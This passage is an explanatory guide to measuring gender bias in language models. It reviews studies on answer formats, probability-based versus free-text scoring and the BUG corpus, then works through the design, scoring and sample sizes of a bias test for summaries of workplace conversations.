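| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The bias reversed direction only in Flan-T5-large, where the new scores are small. In the other three models, it shrank by 72% to 83%. In the other test, which asks models to continue a description, adding the phrase about inferring gender lowered all three bias scores in all four models tested.

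Text that discusses gender probably uses "they" more often than other text, and a model that has learned this would produce the same results without recognizing a test. The results therefore don't show that the models knew they were being tested, and Gao and Kreiss explicitly don't claim that. The cause hardly matters for building a test, because a prompt that mentions gender can only show how the model writes when somebody has mentioned gender, which few people do when they ask for a summary.

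### The form of the answer

An August 2026 study, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on the same 360 questions in three answer formats. The questions came from BBQ, the multiple-choice test about two people from different groups. The models picked an option, rated their agreement with a statement on a scale, or answered in their own words. Another model, Qwen2.5 32B, then sorted the free-form answers into the original options.

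Half of the questions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". On these, the score combines how often the model names somebody anyway with how stereotyped those answers are:

$$\text{Score} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times D$$

Among answers that name one of the two people, $D$ is the percentage that are stereotyped minus the percentage that are counter-stereotyped. The study reports the score and the accuracy, and dividing the score by one minus the accuracy gives $D$.

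| Model | Score, options | Score, own words | "Unknown", options | "Unknown", own words | $D$, options | $D$, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% | 45 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | 9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% | 51 | 27 |

Mistral goes from the most biased model to the least biased because it almost stops naming anybody. When it does name someone in its own words, its answers are at least as stereotyped as before. Part of the change may also come from how Qwen sorted the answers, since the researchers found that it sometimes labelled an answer "unknown" too readily.

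Rating scales hid the bias in another way. On the unanswerable questions, 24.4% of Gemma's ratings strongly favoured the stereotype, but equally strong ratings in the opposite direction cancelled them out, so its average score of −0.1 looked fair. Some of those opposite ratings may only mean that the model rejected a statement it couldn't verify.

The order of the options also affected the score. For questions that used words such as "man" and "woman", Mistral scored 7.4 when "unknown" came first, followed by the man and the woman, and 30.7 when "unknown" came second.

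The study also gave the models 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion survey questions, and measured the distance between their answers and the public's, from 0 (identical) to 1. Mistral was the closest to the public when it picked an option (0.31, against 0.37 for Gemma) and the furthest when it answered on a rating scale (0.23, against 0.16 for Gemma). All three models looked closer to the public on the rating scales, but the study attributes part of that to how it averaged the ratings.

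A test's result can also change when it measures the model's probabilities instead of the text the model writes. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, adapted three tests of misgendering so that each could be run either by checking which pronoun the model gives the highest probability in a fixed sentence or by letting the model continue the text freely. Across six models, the two versions disagreed in 20.2% of cases.

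The two versions agreed in four cases out of five, but for one of the three tests, the published correlations between them, by model and pronoun, ranged only from −0.05 to 0.18. This can happen when a model usually gets the pronoun right in both versions but seldom fails on the same cases in both. A test of summaries should therefore score summaries, even though probabilities are easier to collect.

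### One set of sentences for two tasks

The BUG corpus shows that one collection can serve two tasks. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, the researchers wrote 14 grammatical patterns modelled on the sentences in Winogender and WinoBias, then searched Wikipedia and two collections of medical research for real sentences that fit. Each of the 108,419 sentences they found mentions a job and has a pronoun that should refer to the person who does it.

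The researchers used the same sentences for both tasks but had to change the scoring. For translation, they used three systems to translate the sentences into eight languages and recorded the gender of each translated job title, as WinoMT does. Coreference produces no translation, so they checked whether the program linked the job title to the right pronoun. Both tasks showed a masculine–feminine gap and a stereotype gap. The stereotype gap was 12.4 to 24.3 points in translation and 6.0 points for the coreference program, SpanBERT. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the coreference figure comes from a smaller, human-checked set and the two scores measure different things.

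Using natural sentences created problems that WinoMT avoids. Three-quarters of the pronouns are masculine, and stereotypical pairings are about twice as common as counter-stereotypical ones, so a biased system can have high overall accuracy. The dataset therefore includes a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences. The gender labels are also less certain, as human readers agreed with them in 85% of a sample of about 1,700 sentences.

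One of the mislabelled sentences begins "A physician who respects her autonomy". The pattern matched "her" to the physician, but the word refers to a patient. A system that translates "physician" as masculine would lose a point for a translation that the English allows. Such mistakes could widen the measured stereotype gap, since they count sentences that don't specify a doctor's gender as examples of female doctors.

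The researchers also used BUG as training data. They fine-tuned SpanBERT on its 29,877 counter-stereotypical sentences and tested it on the checked ones.

| SpanBERT | Accuracy | Masculine–feminine gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.1% | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 64.1% | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Fine-tuning on BUG halved the stereotype gap and lowered accuracy by one point. But the training and test sentences came from the same 14 patterns, so the gap might shrink less on other text. BUG can measure bias in both tasks, but the researchers didn't fine-tune a translation system, so the results don't show that training on BUG would reduce bias in translation.

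BUG could serve two tasks because both take a single sentence as input and depend on which person the pronoun refers to. Summarisation needs a longer text. The jobs and pairings from WinoMT can be reused, but someone has to write new material around them.

### A worked example: summaries of conversations

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model that summarises its staff's conversations gets people's gender wrong. To test this, the company needs a more specific question than "Is the model biased?", such as whether the model makes more gender errors about people whose gender goes against the stereotype for their job than about people whose gender fits it. WinoMT measures the same stereotype gap in translation, so the company could also compare a model's results on the two tasks.

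Sitaram and colleagues provide the closest precedent. They wrote 20 meeting scenarios, such as the launch of a new soap brand, and specified the gender of some participants but not others. GPT-4o turned each scenario into a transcript and checked that the transcript followed the instructions, and native speakers corrected the results. GPT-4o then summarised the transcripts. On average across the languages that people checked, 26% of the summaries contained a gender mistake and 70% assumed a gender that the transcript did not specify. These averages include many grammatical-gender languages, so they are a poor guide to English. Twenty transcripts per language are also too few to detect a modest stereotype gap.

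For the company's test, one conversation could be between two hospital managers who are rescheduling a meeting. One of them explains that the surgeon can't come on Tuesday. The conversation has three versions, which differ only in the reason:

- **Feminine:** "she's at a conference"
- **Masculine:** "he's at a conference"
- **No cue:** "there's a conference"

The first two versions form a minimal pair, and the third shows whether the model adds a gender when none is given. "They're at a conference" would be a poor substitute for the third version, because "they" could refer to several people or be the surgeon's own pronoun. A test that includes non-binary people should have a separate version that makes their pronoun clear.

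The same conversation should also appear with "the nurse" in place of "the surgeon". Half the jobs should be stereotyped as men's and half as women's, so that a general preference for one gender doesn't look like a stereotype gap. The surgeon's absence has to matter to the conversation, or most summaries won't mention the surgeon. Some conversations should also use pronouns for other people, because in BUG the stereotype gap in translation grew with the number of pronouns in the sentence, and real conversations contain many pronouns.

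The request should be one that an employee might type, such as "Summarise this for someone who missed the call." It shouldn't mention gender, fairness or accuracy about people, because such guidance can change the results. When Sitaram and colleagues added instructions on inclusive language, mistakes fell to 14% and assumptions to 24%. A test should include such instructions only if the product does.

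Gao and Kreiss recommend varying the prompts and reporting how much the results differ between them. Five ordinary ways of asking for a summary would be a reasonable start. They also suggest adding filler questions, which psychologists use to hide a study's purpose from participants. With a language model, starting a new conversation for each item is simpler and ensures that no two test items appear in the same conversation.

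### Scoring omissions, additions and neutral wording

WinoMT scores each translation as right or wrong. Scoring summaries this way would lose most of their useful information, so the tester should record several outcomes for the surgeon.

| In the summary, the surgeon is ... | Transcript uses "she" or "he" | Transcript has no cue |
|---|---|---|
| the gender in the transcript | Correct | – |
| the other gender | Gender error | – |
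| a woman or a man | – | Added gender; record which |
| "the surgeon" or "they" | Neutral | Neutral |
| absent | Omission | Omission |

The test should count people the model invents separately and record their gender, because they have no counterpart in the transcript. Mekky and colleagues similarly say that an unbiased model summarizing news should mention the main character and add no unrelated gendered content.

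Neutral wording is the hardest outcome to score. Using "the surgeon" instead of a pronoun is harmless, but some people would object if a summary changed a colleague's "she" to "they", and Sitaram and colleagues count that as a form of misgendering when the person's pronouns are known. It is safest to record omitted pronouns and changes to "they" separately, and to compare how often each happens in stereotypical and counter-stereotypical versions of the text. A test that ignored neutral wording would miss cases like those in *ProText*, where models referred to male florists as "they".

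The tester also has to choose what to divide the errors by. Take two imaginary models that each write 100 summaries:

| | Correct | Wrong | Neutral | Errors per summary | Errors when gender appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10% | 25% |
| Model B | 85 | 15 | 0 | 15% | 15% |

Model A produces fewer wrong summaries, but when it does state a gender, it is more likely to be wrong. The same thing happened when Mistral answered BBQ questions in its own words. For the company, errors per summary is the better main score because it shows how many of its staff would be misdescribed. The error rate among summaries that state a gender belongs in the results too, because it helps explain the main score.

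### Checking the program that reads gender

At this scale, a program has to read the summaries. Simple rules, such as taking the first pronoun in the text, can pick up a pronoun that refers to someone else. Che and colleagues had the same problem with stories. Pronoun counts also miss some behaviour. When Subramonian and colleagues had people read 2,400 model outputs, they found that some texts avoided pronouns altogether and others added gendered nouns.

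A language model can keep track of who is who more easily, but its verdicts also need checking. Sitaram and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of native speakers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.42 for gender assumptions and only 0.14 for gender mistakes, while the speakers averaged 0.75 with each other across all the measures. The comparison covers many languages, and English may be easier, but a company that relied on GPT-4o to judge gender mistakes would have got mostly unreliable results.

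The check should use a random sample of summaries, read by at least two people who haven't seen the transcript's version label. Suppose the program detects a share $s$ of the real errors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other summaries. If the true error rate is $e$, the measured rate is

$$e_{\text{measured}} = s\,e + f(1-e)$$

Suppose a program flags a share $s$ of the summaries that contain an error and a share $f$ of those that don't. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the measured gap is $(s - f)$ times the true gap. With $s$ = 0.90 and $f$ = 0.05, a gap of 5 points would shrink to 4.25, which is tolerable. The distortion can be much worse if the rates differ between groups. If the program wrongly flags 2% of summaries about stereotypical pairings and 7% of those about counter-stereotypical pairings, a model that makes no errors will appear to have a stereotype gap of 5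 points. The people who check the program's output therefore have to report $s$ and $f$ separately for each group.

### Deciding what counts before looking

For the main claim, the standard is that the model should make no more errors about female surgeons than about male ones, since nothing justifies a difference. The version without a cue requires choosing a standard. In English, the strictest is that the summary should add no gender, because "the surgeon" is always available. A more lenient standard accepts added genders if "he" and "she" are equally common, or if they match the gender balance of the workforce. Someone who chooses the standard after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look good or bad.

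The tester should also decide in advance how large a gap between the two error rates would still count as negligible. A small test will often miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. If the limit is 5 percentage points, the tester can call the error rates equivalent only if the whole uncertainty range for the gap lies between −5 and 5.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method, which fixes such limits in advance, by adding two checks on the test itself. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance. The other is a positive control, a case with a known effect that the test has to detect. For the conversation summaries, a positive control could be a model secretly instructed to call every surgeon "he" and every nurse "she".

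Steen and Markert used a deliberately biased summariser in this way for their gender-swapped news articles. They also checked whether the swaps made the summaries worse, and whether the results changed when they altered other words in the articles to suit the new gender. The second check matters for conversations too, because changing only the pronouns can leave details that don't fit the new gender, such as a female surgeon mentioning her own prostate operation.

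### How many summaries?

To compare the error rates of two independent groups, the usual approximation for the number of outputs in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. If both rates are near 50% and the difference is 5 points, then

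$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

The company would need about 1,570 summaries of stereotypical versions and as many of counter-stereotypical ones. Rates near 50% require the most summaries, and the number also depends heavily on the size of the difference to be detected.

| Error rates | Difference | Summaries per group |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | 10 points | About 390 |
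| Near 50% | 5 points | About 1,570 |
| Near 50% | 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | About 430 |

The imperfect program from the earlier example would raise the 1,570 to about 2,170, because it shrinks the gap the test has to detect.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, and repeated outputs from one conversation aren't. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. If each situation supplies $m$ outputs to a group and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the group is worth only

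$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the company writes 40 situations and uses each with 40 jobs, it gets 1,600 outputs per group. With a correlation of 0.1 between outputs from the same situation, these are equivalent to about 330 independent outputs. Writing 400 situations and using each with four jobs also gives 1,600 outputs, but these are equivalent to about 1,230 independent ones. Adding situations is therefore a better use of effort than adding jobs or repeated samples. To estimate uncertainty correctly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of single rewordings, and the company could similarly resample whole situations.

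Minimal pairs can reduce the number again, because the two versions of a conversation share everything except the pronoun. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing paired results from two models, and the same reasoning applies to two versions of a conversation. If $d$ is the share of pairs in which one summary has an error and the other doesn't, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect, the number of pairs is roughly

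$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If 20% of pairs differ in this way, 620 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap. The company won't know $d$, so it should run a small pilot first to estimate it.

A test that compares many models can find differences by chance. Ten models make 45 possible comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of these would look significant even if all the models were equally biased. *evalci* corrects for this by adjusting every comparison, including those that the tester doesn't plan to report.

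### What WinoMT can lend

WinoMT's balanced jobs, minimal pairs and stereotype gap all work in the conversation test with little change, because they require only that the input state a person's gender and that the output sometimes repeat it.

Word alignment doesn't carry over from translation to summarization, because a summary may call the surgeon "the doctor", use another description or leave the surgeon out. A summary test also can't assume that each item has one correct gender. If the transcript refers to the surgeon as "she", a summary can use "she" or neutral wording without making a gender error. If the transcript gives no cue, neither "he" nor "she" is supported.

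A similar test could work for reference letters, but it would detect only gender errors, which are rare in English when the request states a gender. Testing for weaker praise would require comparing the content of the two letters in each pair. This comparison could reuse the jobs and minimal pairs, but not the stereotype gap in accuracy.

### Can a model write the test?

Writing 400 believable conversations takes a long time, so it is tempting to leave the work to a language model. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, went further and had a model search for the questions that produce the most bias. GPT-5 mini wrote realistic requests with a slot for the user's sex, race or religion. A second model answered each version three times, and GPT-5 mini judged the answers. For questions about sex, the score was

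$$\text{Fitness} = \text{Bias} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{Relevance}}{5}\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{Acknowledgment}}{5}\right)$$

The judge rated each part from 1 to 5. The score falls if the user's sex matters to the question, as in some medical requests (high relevance), or if the answer openly discusses the bias (high acknowledgment). The program kept high-scoring questions, rewrote others and moved on to new topics, for up to 20 rounds.

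The method finds cases that a person might not think of. In one, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed a 40% share for the user when the user was male, and an equal split of 33% each when the user was female. More than 65% of the final questions testing for sex bias drew a biased answer from at least one of nine models.

That percentage doesn't measure how common bias is, because the program searched for questions that produce it. It tried about 5,100 questions about sex and kept 266. The researchers then removed repetitive or badly written ones and added 18 from an earlier run, for a final set of 145. With only three answers per version, some questions probably also got high scores by luck. Staab and colleagues reduce this problem by testing the final set on models they hadn't used in the search.

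Using one model to write the questions and judge the answers creates another risk, since it may learn to write questions that elicit answers it rates as biased, whether or not they are. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers to the questions about sex, the differences were small and went in both directions. The check against human judgement is less convincing. Of the 75 people who rated the answers, 26 failed an attention check, and the rest saw summaries instead of the full text. Their ratings differed from the judge's about as much as from each other's.

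The questions also state the user's sex outright, often where it has no bearing on the request. Gao and Kreiss found that this kind of cue changes a model's behaviour. When Staab and colleagues replaced these statements with typical names, the scores fell by about 40% on average across sex, race and religion. The scores may have fallen because names are a weaker signal, or because the questions had become less like a test.

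A search like this can find situations where a model goes wrong, but it can't estimate how often the model does so. For the conversation test, a model could instead draft ordinary workplace conversations without seeing any results, as GPT-4o did for Sitaram and colleagues. People would then remove the drafts that sound unnatural and keep the rest, whether or not they produce any bias.
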